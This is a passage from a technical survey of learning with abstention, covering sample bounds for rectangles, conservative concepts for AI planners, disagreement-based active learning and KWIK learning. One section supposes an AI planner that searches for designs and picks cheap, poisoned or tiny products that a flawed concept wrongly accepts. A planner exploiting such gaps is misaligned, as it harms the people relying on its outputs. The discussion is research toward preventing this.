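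A short argument gives the number of examples needed. The smallest rectangle lies inside the true one, so all errors fall between their edges. If the true rectangle has a probability of at most ε, even missing it entirely costs no more than ε. Otherwise, draw a strip along the inside of each of its four edges, each just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If every strip contains at least one example, the smallest rectangle reaches into all four, and the missed area has probability at most ε. One strip gets none of m examples with probability at most (1 − ε/4)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm/4), so the chance that any strip is empty is at most 4e^(−εm/4). This is at most δ when

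m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ)

For ε = δ = 0.05, that takes 351 examples.

With d measurements there are 2d edges, and the bound becomes (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ), which is 2,397 examples for ten measurements and 33,177 for a hundred. This growth is modest, but a system that records too many measurements for its number of examples will reject nearly everything. If the measurements are independent and continuous, a new screwdriver falls inside the range of m earlier ones on each measurement with probability 1 − 2/(m + 1). With 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 measurements, about 86% of new screwdrivers fall outside the box on at least one measurement.

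### Keeping a planner away from edge cases

Taylor and colleagues proposed conservative concepts for systems that search for ways to satisfy a goal. They imagine an AI system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make screwdrivers. If it learns the simplest concept that fits, it may produce extremely tiny screwdrivers, because they are cheap to make and still count. If it learns the smallest possible concept, it may accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen and conclude that it can't make any more, because it can't copy them exactly. They suggest a concept between these two, defined as the set of objects that are unambiguously positive. MIRI's talk makes the same point with toxic and very small sandwiches. A conservative system might reject some good sandwiches, but that is less risky than accepting bad ones.

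The rectangles show why this is attractive. Suppose a system has to make burritos, and one of its measurements is the amount of botulinum toxin. If every burrito in the training set happens to contain none, the smallest box allows none, and the system rejects poisoned burritos without having seen one and without anyone having to anticipate this particular poison. The forum post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* takes a similar approach for burritos described atom by atom. It uses only positive examples to mark out regions free of edge cases, rather than classifying burritos into two categories.

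But if toxin isn't among the measurements, a poisoned burrito of normal size and weight lies inside the box. Every consistent rule wrongly accepts it, because no rule in the class can distinguish it from a safe one. In discussing ambiguity, Taylor and colleagues write that the trick is to have the right variables and that this is hard in practice. Adding every conceivable measurement doesn't solve the problem, because the system then rejects most good burritos. The paper's screwdriver example also assumes detailed 3D scans. A system given only camera images might accept a convincing picture of a screwdriver.

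A search makes rare mistakes in the concept much more dangerous. If the concept wrongly accepts one bad design for every million good ones, a factory that picks accepted designs at random will almost never build a bad one. But if the bad designs are the cheapest, a planner that compares ten million accepted designs and builds the cheapest will almost certainly choose a bad one. An error rate measured on random examples therefore gives little reassurance about a planner that searches. Taylor and colleagues point to *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. In one example from MIRI's talk, a tiny change to a picture of a panda made a network label it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

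Taylor and colleagues considered several remedies and found problems with each. Engineers can add strange objects to the training set, but people may struggle to label them correctly, and the trained system will still accept other strange objects. Engineers can train a second network to tell the system's products from real screwdrivers, but it may detect differences that the system cannot physically remove, such as the exact shade of the paint. They can also compress each object into a few important features and require new objects to match on those. This would shrink the box to a manageable number of dimensions, but a learned network does the compression, and some odd objects may have the same compressed features as normal ones. Anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, might catch some of these, and Taylor and colleagues suggest combining the two methods and looking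 for where they fail.

Christiano (2016) objected to the idea itself, in a comment on Yudkowsky's version of the burrito example. If the system has to guess from examples what people mean by "burrito", he saw little hope that it would generalise as intended. If a burrito is instead defined as whatever some actual checking process would accept, given enough time, he argued that a system able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could use it to earn high reward without any special method, so the designers don't need to build conservatism in. This second argument depends on the checking process being able to recognise a poisoned burrito.

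A comment in the forum thread *What we’re actually doing is here is defining “automated ontology identification”* defends using concepts whose boundaries aren't fully defined. In its example, a planner that must keep a diamond safe needs a concept that classifies the easy cases and some of the hard ones. It can treat the rest as ambiguous, because it only has to find one plan under which the diamond is clearly safe. This answers the worry that nobody can draw the full boundary of a concept. It doesn't help with bad plans that the concept wrongly classifies as clearly safe, and a strong search is likely to find those. Taylor and colleagues left open what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, and whether the intuitive idea corresponds to any single mathematical property.

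## Requesting labels only where consistent rules disagree

The consistent selective strategy learns nothing from the inputs it declines. If a person can label them, each label removes at least one rule from the version space, so the learner has to abstain less often later. *Active learning* is the study of learners that choose which labels to request. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner started the approach based on disagreement in 1994, with an algorithm that now carries their initials, CAL:

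1. Start with every rule in the hypothesis class.
2. Draw the next unlabelled input.
3. If two remaining rules disagree about it, request its label and delete the rules that get it wrong. Otherwise, move on without a label.
4. When the budget for labels runs out, return any remaining rule.

Suppose CAL starts from the four cat rules and receives the 100 new pictures from the earlier example. It skips the 90 ordinary cats and dogs because the rules agree on them. If a lion comes before the first dachshund, CAL requests labels for the first lion and the first dachshund, then skips every other picture. If a dachshund comes first, its label leaves only rule A, so CAL requests no more labels.

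In the realizable case, CAL loses no information by skipping points on which all consistent rules agree, because their shared label is the true one and requesting it would rule out none of them. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014) point out in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* that CAL therefore always has the same version space as a learner that requests every label. Balsubramani describes an abstention as a label request in disguise, and CAL requests a label exactly where the consistent selective strategy would abstain. Requesting labels this way comes close to the inductive ambiguity identification that Taylor and colleagues wanted.

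### Fifteen labels instead of two thousand

Suppose a designer wants to learn a threshold on the interval from 0 to 1 with an error rate of 0.001. As before, the gap around the true threshold has an average probability of at most 2/(m + 1) after m examples. A passive learner, which gets a label for every input it draws, needs 1,999 labels to bring this bound down to 0.001.

CAL draws the same 1,999 inputs. It requests the first label, and after that it requests the label of input number t only if that input falls into the gap left by the earlier ones, which has probability at most 2/t. The expected number of requests is therefore at most

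1 + 2(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,999) ≈ 15.4

For an error rate of one in a million, the passive learner needs about two million labels and CAL about 29. Theorists call such reductions exponential because the number of labels grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. A learner that first collects all 1,999 inputs and then runs a binary search over them needs only 11 labels.

CAL does not reduce the number of unlabelled inputs needed, so it is useful where inputs are easy to collect and a labeller's time is scarce. The calculation also assumes that inputs are drawn independently, since an adversary could place every input in the gap.

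CAL returns a rule that answers on every input, and the rule's low error rate applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data. A designer who expects the source to change can instead keep the whole version space and apply the consistent selective strategy, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the source.

### The disagreement coefficient

In 2007, Hanneke introduced a measure of how well CAL's approach suits a given problem. Let B(f\*, r) be the set of rules that differ from the true rule f\* on at most a fraction r of inputs, and let ΔB(f\*, r) be the probability that an input falls where some of these rules disagree. The *disagreement coefficient* is

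θ(r₀) = sup ΔB(f\*, r)/r over all r > r₀

or 1 if that is larger. It compares the size of the region still in doubt with the largest error that any rule in the set can make.

For thresholds with continuously distributed inputs, a rule within distance r of the true one can have its threshold too far left or right by up to r, measured in probability. Together these rules disagree on a region of probability 2r, so the coefficient is 2. For singletons, all rules are at distance zero from each other, but together they disagree on every point, so the ratio is 1/r, the largest possible value.

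Linear separators through the centre of a sphere fall between these cases. If inputs are uniform on the sphere, two boundaries at an angle of α radians disagree on a fraction α/π of them, so two rules within distance r of each other have boundaries at an angle of at most πr. When the number of dimensions k is large, most of the sphere lies close to any boundary through its centre, so the narrow band that the tilted boundaries sweep out has a probability of about r√(2πk). Dividing by r gives a coefficient of about 25 in 100 dimensions. Wiener and colleagues report Hanneke's result that θ(r₀) is within a factor of 4 of the smaller of π√k and 1/r₀.

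To see how the coefficient limits the number of labels, suppose every remaining rule has an error of at most r. The next input then needs a label with probability at most θr. Halving the largest remaining error takes on the order of d/r further inputs, where d is the VC dimension, so about θd of them need labels, however small r is. Getting from an error of 1 to 0.001 takes about ten halvings. In general, the number of labels is of the order of

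θ · d · log(1/ε)

if we ignore smaller logarithmic factors. For the sphere this comes to k^(3/2) log(1/ε).

Wiener and colleagues also report that, for linear separators under other distributions, the coefficient grows more slowly than 1/r₀ if the inputs have a density. This is enough for CAL to beat passive learning eventually. The coefficient stays bounded if the density is bounded, covers a bounded region and is continuous at some point where the true boundary crosses that region. This bound depends on the true rule, so a designer can't calculate it in advance. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on the coefficient for decision trees.

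### Why label requests and abstentions rise and fall together

The probability that CAL requests the next input's label equals the current abstention rate of the consistent selective strategy, so CAL's expected number of requests is the sum of the abstention rates at each step. If the rate after t examples is about c/t, CAL is expected to request about c ln m labels over m inputs. If the rate never falls below 10%, it is expected to request at least a tenth of all labels.

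There is also an implication in the other direction. The labels that CAL has requested are enough to determine the version space, so there are at least as many of them as there are members of the version space compression set. If CAL makes few requests, that set is small. Wiener and colleagues proved that a small compression set in turn limits abstentions. If it has n̂ members after m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the abstention rate is at most

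(10 n̂ ln(em/n̂) + 4 ln(2/δ))/m

Unlike the earlier bound by El-Yaniv and Wiener, this bound does not include the complexity of the regions where rules agree. A learner can calculate it from its training set without knowing the distribution, but it is loose. For thresholds with 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it guarantees an abstention rate of at most 0.25%, while the actual average rate is at most 0.002%.

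El-Yaniv and Wiener used the compression set to analyse CAL in 2012. Wiener and colleagues later proved an equivalence for classes of finite VC dimension on which passive learning needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels. For these classes, CAL's label count grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε) exactly when the abstention rate falls as fast as 1/m times a power of log m. Both hold exactly when the disagreement coefficient and the compression set grow no faster than powers of a logarithm. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), by Hanneke and Yang, shows that the size of the compression set equals a quantity from the theory of teaching, the fewest labelled examples that determine the labels of all the others.

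Results about one problem therefore carry over to the other. The abstention bound for Gaussian mixtures in the previous section implies that CAL needs exponentially fewer labels there than passive learning. On the two arcs, where the selective strategy abstains on every unseen point, CAL requests every label. If CAL has requested five of the last 10,000 labels, a designer can expect the selective strategy to abstain on roughly 0.05% of further inputs from the same source.

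### The worst distribution

A designer may not know the distribution of inputs well enough to calculate the coefficient. Hanneke and Yang's *star number* covers the worst case over all distributions. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a central rule and, for each input in the set, another rule that differs from the central one on that input and on no other input in the set.

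The star number of thresholds is 2, because a threshold can move past the nearest input on either side but can't pass a more distant input without also passing the nearer one. The star number of straight lines in the plane is infinite. For any number of points on a circle, one line leaves them all on its positive side, and for each point there is another line that cuts off only that point. If 1,000 such points are equally likely and all are positive, a learner can't rule out an error until it has requested all 1,000 labels.

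The disagreement coefficient is at most the star number s for every distribution. Hanneke and Yang proved that exponential savings are possible under every distribution if and only if s is finite, provided that the best possible rule is in the class and any label noise is bounded. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) note in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* that s is infinite in many natural cases.

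Active learning can still help when the star number is infinite. On the circle, a learner that guesses "all positive" is right without a single label, although it can't confirm this. *Activized Learning* (2012) proves that, without noise, any passive algorithm for a class of finite VC dimension can be converted into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, for all nontrivial rules and distributions. But a low error rate that the learner can't confirm doesn't help it decide where it can safely answer.

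The learner might also do better if it could invent inputs and ask for their labels (*membership queries*). With these, it needs close to n log(1/ε) labels to learn a linear separator in n dimensions, under every distribution. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, asks when a learner restricted to sampled inputs can match this. For boundaries through the origin, only the direction of an input matters. The learner then needs on the order of n log³ n · log(n/(εδ)) labels if every plane through the origin (or its equivalent in higher dimensions) has probability zero and every open set of directions, taken together with its mirror image, has positive probability. Without either condition, there are distributions that force it to request on the order of 1/ε labels, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

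Reducing the number of labels can require an enormous number of unlabelled inputs. For any number of unlabelled inputs fixed in advance, Sharma constructs a distribution in three or more dimensions that meets both conditions but still requires on the order of 1/ε labels. Bounding the number of unlabelled inputs therefore requires further assumptions about the distribution.

A learner may also need many labels when one label is rare. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) finds that, for Gaussian inputs and boundaries that may lie far from the origin, no learner restricted to sampled inputs can always succeed with few labels. Sharma puts the minimum number of labels for a pool of m inputs at roughly n/(ε log m), so going from a million inputs to a trillion only halves it. With membership queries and no noise, the learner can find the rare label by asking about points extremely far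 from the origin.

Some learners ask how two inputs compare as well as what their labels are. Edelman and Goel (2026) describe a line of research on these comparison queries in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*. A small set of answers can sometimes certify the labels of many other inputs, and some of these learners may abstain on the rest.

### How noise adds to the label count

One wrong label can make CAL permanently inaccurate. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the true threshold is 0.5, and an input at 0.3 wrongly gets the label 1. CAL deletes every threshold above 0.3, including the true one. The remaining rules all assign label 1 to inputs between 0.3 and 0.5, so CAL never requests labels there and misclassifies at least 20% of all inputs, however many labels it requests elsewhere.

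Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, gave the first active-learning algorithm that works with arbitrary noise, A², assuming only that examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A² requests labels for a random batch of examples from the disagreement region and calculates upper and lower confidence limits for each rule's error. It deletes a rule only if the rule's lower limit is above another rule's upper limit, so a single bad label doesn't eliminate a good rule. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, notes that A² provably never does significantly worse than passive learning that picks the rule with the fewest training errors.

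For thresholds, A² needs only about log(1/ε) labels to come within ε of the best rule, as long as ε is more than 16 times that rule's own error rate. Below that level, noise starts to account for most of the labels needed. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy explain why with an example adapted from Kääriäinen (2006). Suppose there is only one possible input, so the learner gains nothing by choosing which inputs to label. The input's label is 1 with probability either 0.51 or 0.49, so choosing the better answer means finding which way a nearly fair coin is biased. It takes about 6,800 labels for the majority to be right with 95% probability, and the number grows with 1/ε² as the bias ε shrinks.

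Kääriäinen showed that a hypothesis class that lacks the true rule can have the same effect without any noise. Suppose two rules in the class disagree on a very large set of inputs, where one is right on 51% of the set and the other on 49%. Each input has a fixed label, but the label of a randomly chosen input is again like the toss of a nearly fair coin. If the best rule in the class has error rate ν, the learner may need on the order of (ν/ε)² labels. For ν = 5% and ε = 0.1%, that is 2,500 labels, ignoring constant factors, and making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number by 100. Kääriäinen concluded that exponential savings "should not be expected in realistic models of active learning".

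Smaller savings are available for every hypothesis class. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025), Hanneke proved that the leading term in the optimal number of labels is smaller than in passive learning by a factor proportional to ν, the error rate of the best rule. If ν is 5%, the term is about one-twentieth as large, up to a constant. Earlier general bounds multiplied this term by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity, which could cancel the savings. The number of labels still grows with 1/ε².

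### Abstaining instead of settling a close call

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy avoid this growth by letting the final classifier abstain for a loss slightly below 1/2, the average loss of a random guess. They write the abstention loss as 1/2 − p, for example 0.49, and compare the classifier's total loss with the error rate of the best rule in the class, which is not allowed to abstain. In the example with one input, the best answer has an average loss of 0.49, and abstaining has the same loss but requires no labels.

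Their algorithm works in rounds, each drawing about twice as many inputs as the last. Like A², it requests labels only in the disagreement region and deletes rules that do clearly worse than the best. It then checks how often two of the remaining rules disagree. If they disagree rarely, the disagreement coefficient guarantees that the remaining disagreement region is small, and the next round proceeds as usual.

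If the remaining rules disagree often, the algorithm stops. Suppose two rules with equal error rates disagree on 20% of inputs. Exactly one of them is right on each of those inputs, so each rule makes 10 errors there per 100 inputs overall. If an abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, abstaining on all 20 counts as 9.8 errors. A classifier that answers where the two rules agree and abstains elsewhere is therefore better than either rule, and the learner doesn't need to find out which rule is better. The algorithm pairs the rule that fits the labels best with each of the other remaining rules, builds a classifier of this kind from each pair, and returns the one with the lowest total loss from errors and abstentions.

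For any distribution of inputs and labels, the number of labels is of the order of

(d · θ(ε/p)/p²) · log²(d/(pεδ))

For thresholds, the number of labels grows with log²(1/ε), even if labels are noisy or the true rule isn't in the class. But when the penalty for abstaining is 0.49, p is 0.01 and the factor 1/p² is 10,000. Ignoring δ and the constants, the formula then gives about 2.7 million labels for ε = 0.001, more than the million from 1/ε². At smaller errors it gives fewer, with about 5 million labels for ε = 0.00001, compared with ten billion. With a penalty of 0.40, it gives about 17,000 for ε = 0.001. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy argue from an earlier lower bound that the dependence on p can't be much better.

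The classifier rarely abstains unnecessarily. If the best possible rule is in the class and noise flips each label with probability 25%, it abstains on at most 0.8% of inputs for ε = 0.001. However, the guarantee covers only the total loss, so some answers may be wrong, and the method doesn't suit a designer who needs every answer to be right. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy call limiting the total loss a less ambitious goal than that of selective classification, where every answer must match the best rule in the class.

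Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy found that when the best possible rule may lie outside the class, a learner that cannot abstain is guaranteed exponential savings in labels under every distribution with bounded noise only if the class meets two conditions. Its star number must be finite, and there must be a limit on how many inputs any two of its rules can disagree about. They doubt that any nontrivial class of interest meets both conditions, and even thresholds fail the second.

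Their algorithm must track every remaining rule, which is rarely practical for a rich class. Zhu and Nowak gave a computationally efficient algorithm with a similar reduction in labels in 2022. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks, where the number of labels needed grows as a power of log(1/ε) if the classifier may abstain. The analysis assumes that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input and that the chosen set of networks approximates that probability well everywhere.

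## Never answering wrongly on inputs chosen by an adversary: KWIK learning

The consistent selective strategy still makes no errors when an adversary picks the inputs, but the earlier limits on its abstentions no longer apply, because they assume independent draws. Li and colleagues designed KWIK learning for this situation. A KWIK learner must be right every time it answers and must keep its total number of abstentions below a fixed limit, whatever the inputs.

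### The protocol

A run goes as follows:

1. The learner and the adversary both know the hypothesis class, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ.
2. The adversary picks the true rule from the class.
3. In each round, the adversary picks an input, and the learner answers or abstains.
4. An answer must be within ε of the true output. A single answer outside this tolerance makes the whole run a failure.
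5. If the learner abstains, it observes the true output or a noisy version of it, such as the toss of a coin whose probability of heads is the true output. If it answers, it observes nothing.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of abstentions must not exceed a limit B(ε, δ), called the *KWIK bound*, however long the run lasts. Ideally this bound is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the quantities that describe the class, such as the number of input variables.

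Because the guarantee holds even when an adversary picks every input, it also covers learners whose actions determine their next inputs. These inputs change as the learner's behaviour improves, so they don't follow a fixed distribution.

A KWIK learner sees a label only after it abstains, so if it answers wrongly, it gets no sign of the error and may repeat it in every later round. In the mistake-bound model, the learner sees the true label in every round and can correct itself.

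Accuracy is guaranteed only if the true rule is in the class, but the cap on abstentions must hold even if it isn't. Suppose a learner assumes that y = wx for some unknown w, while the true relation is y = x². It abstains on x = 1, observes 1 and concludes that w = 1. It then answers 2 for x = 2 and 10 for x = 10, but the true outputs are 4 and 100. Because it never abstains again, it never sees a label that would reveal the problem. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) tries to overcome a major limitation of this kind.

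### Memorising inputs and eliminating rules

If outputs are noise-free and there are finitely many inputs, the learner can abstain the first time it sees each input, store the output, and repeat it whenever the input recurs. The KWIK bound of this *memorization* algorithm is the number of possible inputs. The algorithm works for any class because it doesn't use the class.

The *enumeration* algorithm uses the consistent selective strategy and receives the correct label after each abstention. It abstains only when the remaining rules disagree, so each label eliminates at least one of them. The true rule always survives, so a learner that starts with K rules abstains at most K − 1 times.

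For the four cat rules, the bound is three abstentions. If rule A is true, the adversary can force all three. An animal at (4, 5.5) is a cat under every rule except B, so its label eliminates only B. The lion then eliminates C, and the dachshund eliminates D.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between memorization and enumeration with a bar and its regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the list of patrons present whether there will be a fight, but doesn't know who the two are. With 20 patrons there are 2²⁰ possible lists, so memorization may need over a million abstentions. There are only 20 · 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 379. Enumeration can also answer some questions before it has any data. For example,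 if all the patrons are present, there will be no fight whichever pair is correct.

Enumeration may still be impractical, because a class can contain exponentially many rules. Balsubramani points out that storing them all would take exponential memory. For some classes, a learner can track the version space without listing its members.

### Linear functions

Suppose each input is a list of n numbers and the output is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights and no noise. The class is infinite, but the KWIK bound is only n. The learner stores each input on which it abstains, together with the output. If a new input is a linear combination of stored inputs, the same combination of their outputs gives the right answer, whatever the weights are. Otherwise the learner abstains. The stored inputs are always linearly independent, so there are never more than n of them.

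Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent repeatedly travels through a network of roads. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights are (1, 2, 0), but the agent doesn't know them. On its first trip it finds that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. By subtraction, a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. These observations don't determine the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1), so the agent abstains on it.

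An ordinary regression algorithm might fit the weights (1, 1, 1), which match both observations. It would then correctly estimate the cost of the route already taken at 13, but estimate the cost of the route through the unknown road at 14, when it is really 12. An agent that relied on these estimates would always take the higher-cost route and never collect the observation that could correct them.

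Exact numerical outputs are very informative. If the learner received only whether the weighted sum was above some threshold, the problem would be like learning thresholds on a line, where an adversary can force abstentions indefinitely. The class of distances to an unknown point in the plane also has informative outputs. Li and colleagues' learner abstains at most three times on this class, because three circles around points that don't lie on one line meet in at most one point.

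### Learning from noisy outputs

The coin learner described earlier needs 185 abstentions for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For ε = 0.01 it needs 18,445, because a tolerance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tosses. If it could observe the probability of heads directly, one abstention would be enough. Estimating all the probabilities of an n-sided die takes on the order of (n/ε²) ln(n/δ) abstentions.

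Noise makes linear regression much harder, because a combination of a few stored outputs is no longer reliable. Strehl and Littman solved this problem in 2008 with a learner that predicts by least squares and abstains if either of two measures of uncertainty is too high. The first measures how much the noise in earlier outputs affects the prediction. If the learner has seen the same input 100 times, the prediction gives each of those outputs a weight of 1/100, and the noise in their average is about a tenth of the noise in a single output. The second measures how much of the new input lies in directions that the earlier inputs hardly cover. If every earlier input was a multiple of (1, 0), the learner has no basis for an answer on (0, 1), however many observations it has.

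The KWIK bound for this learner is on the order of n³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 10 variables and ε = 0.1, this gives n³/ε⁴ = ten million.

Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, combined the two measures into one. Their learner adds an invented observation for each variable, with an output of zero. It abstains when these invented observations could noticeably affect a prediction, because it then has too little real data. It measures this by the length of Qx, where x is the new input and Q is the inverse of a matrix that summarizes the inputs seen so far. If x has length 1 and the learner has seen only x, m times, the length of Qx is 1/(m + 1).

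A short proof then bounds the number of abstentions. The sum of the diagonal entries of Q starts at n and stays positive. If the learner abstains whenever the length of Qx is at least α, each abstention lowers this sum by at least α²/2, so the learner abstains at most 2n/α² times. Walsh and colleagues set α to roughly ε², which gives a bound of the order of n/ε⁴.

However, their proof that the answers are accurate has a gap. It adds up the chances of error over all answered inputs and uses the same argument about Q to limit how many answered inputs there can be at each level of uncertainty. That argument requires Q to change after answers too, so the learner would have to see a label in every round. In the KWIK protocol, Q changes only after abstentions, and the adversary can keep presenting inputs that the learner answers. A refined analysis gives a bound comparable to the earlier n³/ε⁴,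 which is also the bound Balsubramani lists.

An *oblivious* adversary fixes all its inputs before the run starts, while an *adaptive* one chooses them in response to the learner. For noisy regression against an oblivious adversary, Balsubramani reports a much better bound of about n/ε², or 1,000 in the same example. An adaptive adversary can see which way the noise has pushed the learner's estimates and choose the input where they are furthest off.

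### Building larger learners from smaller ones

Li and colleagues also showed how to combine KWIK learners. If the inputs fall into k separate groups, the designer can run one learner for each group. The abstentions add up, and each learner needs a failure probability of δ/k to keep the total below δ. Suppose a delivery company wants to know the chance of delay at each of 50 junctions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Each coin learner needs 381 abstentions, instead of the 185 it would need on its own, for a total of 19,050. Abstentions also add up when the output is a list of k quantities with a learner for each, and the combined learner abstains whenever any of them does.

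A designer may also have k classes without knowing which contains the true rule. In the noise-free case, the *union* algorithm runs a learner for each class. It abstains if any learner abstains or if two disagree, and then discards every learner that answered wrongly. Disagreements can cause at most k − 1 abstentions, because each eliminates at least one learner.

For example, the output might be the distance |x − c| from an unknown point c or a linear function mx + b. The combined learner abstains on x = 2 and x = 8 and observes the outputs 2 and 4. The only distance function that fits has c = 4, and the only line that fits is x/3 + 4/3. These two functions disagree at x = 1, where they give 3 and 5/3, so the combined learner abstains a third time. It observes 3 and discards the line.

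When outputs are noisy, one observation can't show which learner is wrong. *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) describes someone who moves to a new town where k meteorologists each announce a chance of rain every morning. One of them always gives the true probability, but the newcomer sees only whether it rains.

Diuk and colleagues' algorithm compares squared errors. The squared error of a forecast q is (q − 1)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, this averages p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p. On days when the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.5 has one of 0.25. The algorithm works as follows:

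1. If all remaining forecasts are within ε of each other, answer with the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
2. Otherwise, abstain and observe whether it rains.
3. For each pair of meteorologists whose forecasts differ by at least ε/2, add the difference between their squared errors to a running total.
4. Once a pair has had on the order of (1/ε²) ln(k/δ) such comparisons, discard whichever of the two has the larger total error.

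The learner abstains at most on the order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) times, and Diuk and colleagues proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Algorithms that combine expert advice usually lose only an amount proportional to ln k compared with the best expert, but they always predict and are allowed some bad predictions. The KWIK bound has a factor of k because a KWIK learner isn't allowed bad predictions, and the adversary can arrange the days so that the learner has to rule out the false meteorologists one at a time.

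The meteorologists can be KWIK learners too, in which case their abstentions are added to the total. One of Diuk and colleagues' test problems has eight computers in a ring, where the chance that a computer is running at the next step depends on itself and its two neighbours. If a learner is given only the fact that this chance depends on three of the eight computers, there are 56 possible sets of three. Each set becomes a meteorologist that estimates a separate probability for every combination of running and failed computers in the set.

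### The price of never being wrong

Any KWIK learner can become a mistake-bound learner with the same bound by guessing whenever it would have abstained. The reverse conversion can increase the bound exponentially. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give an example in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, using singletons over strings of n bits, where each rule labels exactly one string positive. A mistake-bound learner can predict "negative" until it makes a mistake, which identifies the rule, so it makes at most one mistake. A KWIK learner must abstain on every new string until it has seen the positive one or only one possibility is left. The adversary can keep the positive string for last, which forces 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions (1,048,575 for 20 bits).

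More useful classes have the same problem. A *conjunction* is a rule such as "the valve may open only if conditions 2, 5 and 9 all hold". Li and colleagues note that with n possible conditions, each of which may also appear negated, a mistake-bound learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes if it guesses "no" when uncertain. But suppose all n conditions are required, and the adversary presents the situation where none holds, then those where exactly one holds, then exactly two, and so on. Each time, the valve might need exactly the conditions that hold. No earlier "no" rules this out, because every earlier situation lacked at least one of them. A KWIK learner therefore has to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, until the only situation left is the one where every condition holds.

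The following classes each contain 1,024 rules. A *parity* rule outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in some unknown set are 1.

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | KWIK bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Singletons over 10-bit strings | 1 | 1 | 1,023 |
| Conjunctions of 10 conditions, without negation | 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Parities of 10 bits | 10 | 10 | 10 |

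The learner needs few abstentions for parities because they are linear functions in arithmetic modulo 2, so it can combine stored inputs as it does in noise-free regression. Whenever parity rules disagree about an input, the remaining rules split evenly between the two labels, so learning the correct label eliminates half of them. With the other three classes, the adversary can always find an input on which a single rule disagrees with all the others. Sayedi and colleagues proved that K − 1 is the best possible bound for any class where every set of two or more remaining rules has such an input.

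A KWIK learner can't avoid abstaining by predicting the label that most of the remaining rules give. After it has seen a thousand of the million strings, all labeled negative, all but one of the remaining singletons label the next new string negative, but the adversary may have chosen the exception. The size of the majority isn't evidence about the true rule, because that rule wasn't drawn at random.

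Randomising hardly helps either. Suppose the learner says "negative" on some unseen string with probability 10%. The adversary knows the algorithm, so it can make that string the positive one, and the run then fails with probability 10%. With δ = 0.05, the learner can therefore guess "negative" on each string with probability at most 5%, which avoids at most about one abstention in twenty. The calculation is very different if the learner is allowed even a few mistakes, as the next section explains.

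### Which classes have a usable bound

In 2008, Li and colleagues knew of no counterpart in KWIK learning to the VC dimension in PAC learning, and listed finding one as an open problem. They could only collect examples of learnable classes. Besides those above, the list includes any table of separate probabilities, such as the chance that each action in each state of a small system leads to each possible next state. Walsh and colleagues added the probabilities of effects that can look alike. If a robot already holds two objects, an action that might make it pick up one or the other has no visible result, so the learner knows only that one of the two effects occurred. The probability of this observation is the sum of the two effects' probabilities, so the learner can estimate the separate probabilities by linear regression.

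For noise-free problems with two labels, the best possible KWIK bound is essentially the *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 to analyse agents that explore by trying options that might turn out well. Take a true rule and a sequence of inputs such that, for each input, some other rule in the class agrees with the true one on all earlier inputs but disagrees on this one. A learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on every input in such a sequence, and enumeration abstains only on inputs of this kind. The length of the longest such sequence is therefore exactly the best possible KWIK bound. Russo and Van Roy's definition is slightly looser because it lets both rules change from one input to the next, but later versions keep one of them fixed. The dimension defined in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension* reduces to the same number if the learner may make no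 mistakes.

The star number from the previous section is similar but stricter, because each alternative rule has to agree with the central rule on all the other inputs, including later ones. For the 1,024 thresholds, the star number is 2, while the KWIK bound is 1,023. It follows from *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2022), by Gene Li, Kamath and colleagues, that a class with two labels has a finite KWIK bound exactly when its star number and Littlestone dimension are both finite. Both are infinite for straight lines in the plane.

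For numerical outputs, Russo and Van Roy's definition includes a scale ε. A new input is independent of the earlier ones if two rules can differ by more than ε on it while their squared differences on the earlier inputs add up to at most ε². The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of the earlier ones at the same scale, which may be ε or larger. For linear functions of n variables, the dimension is on the order of n log(1/ε).

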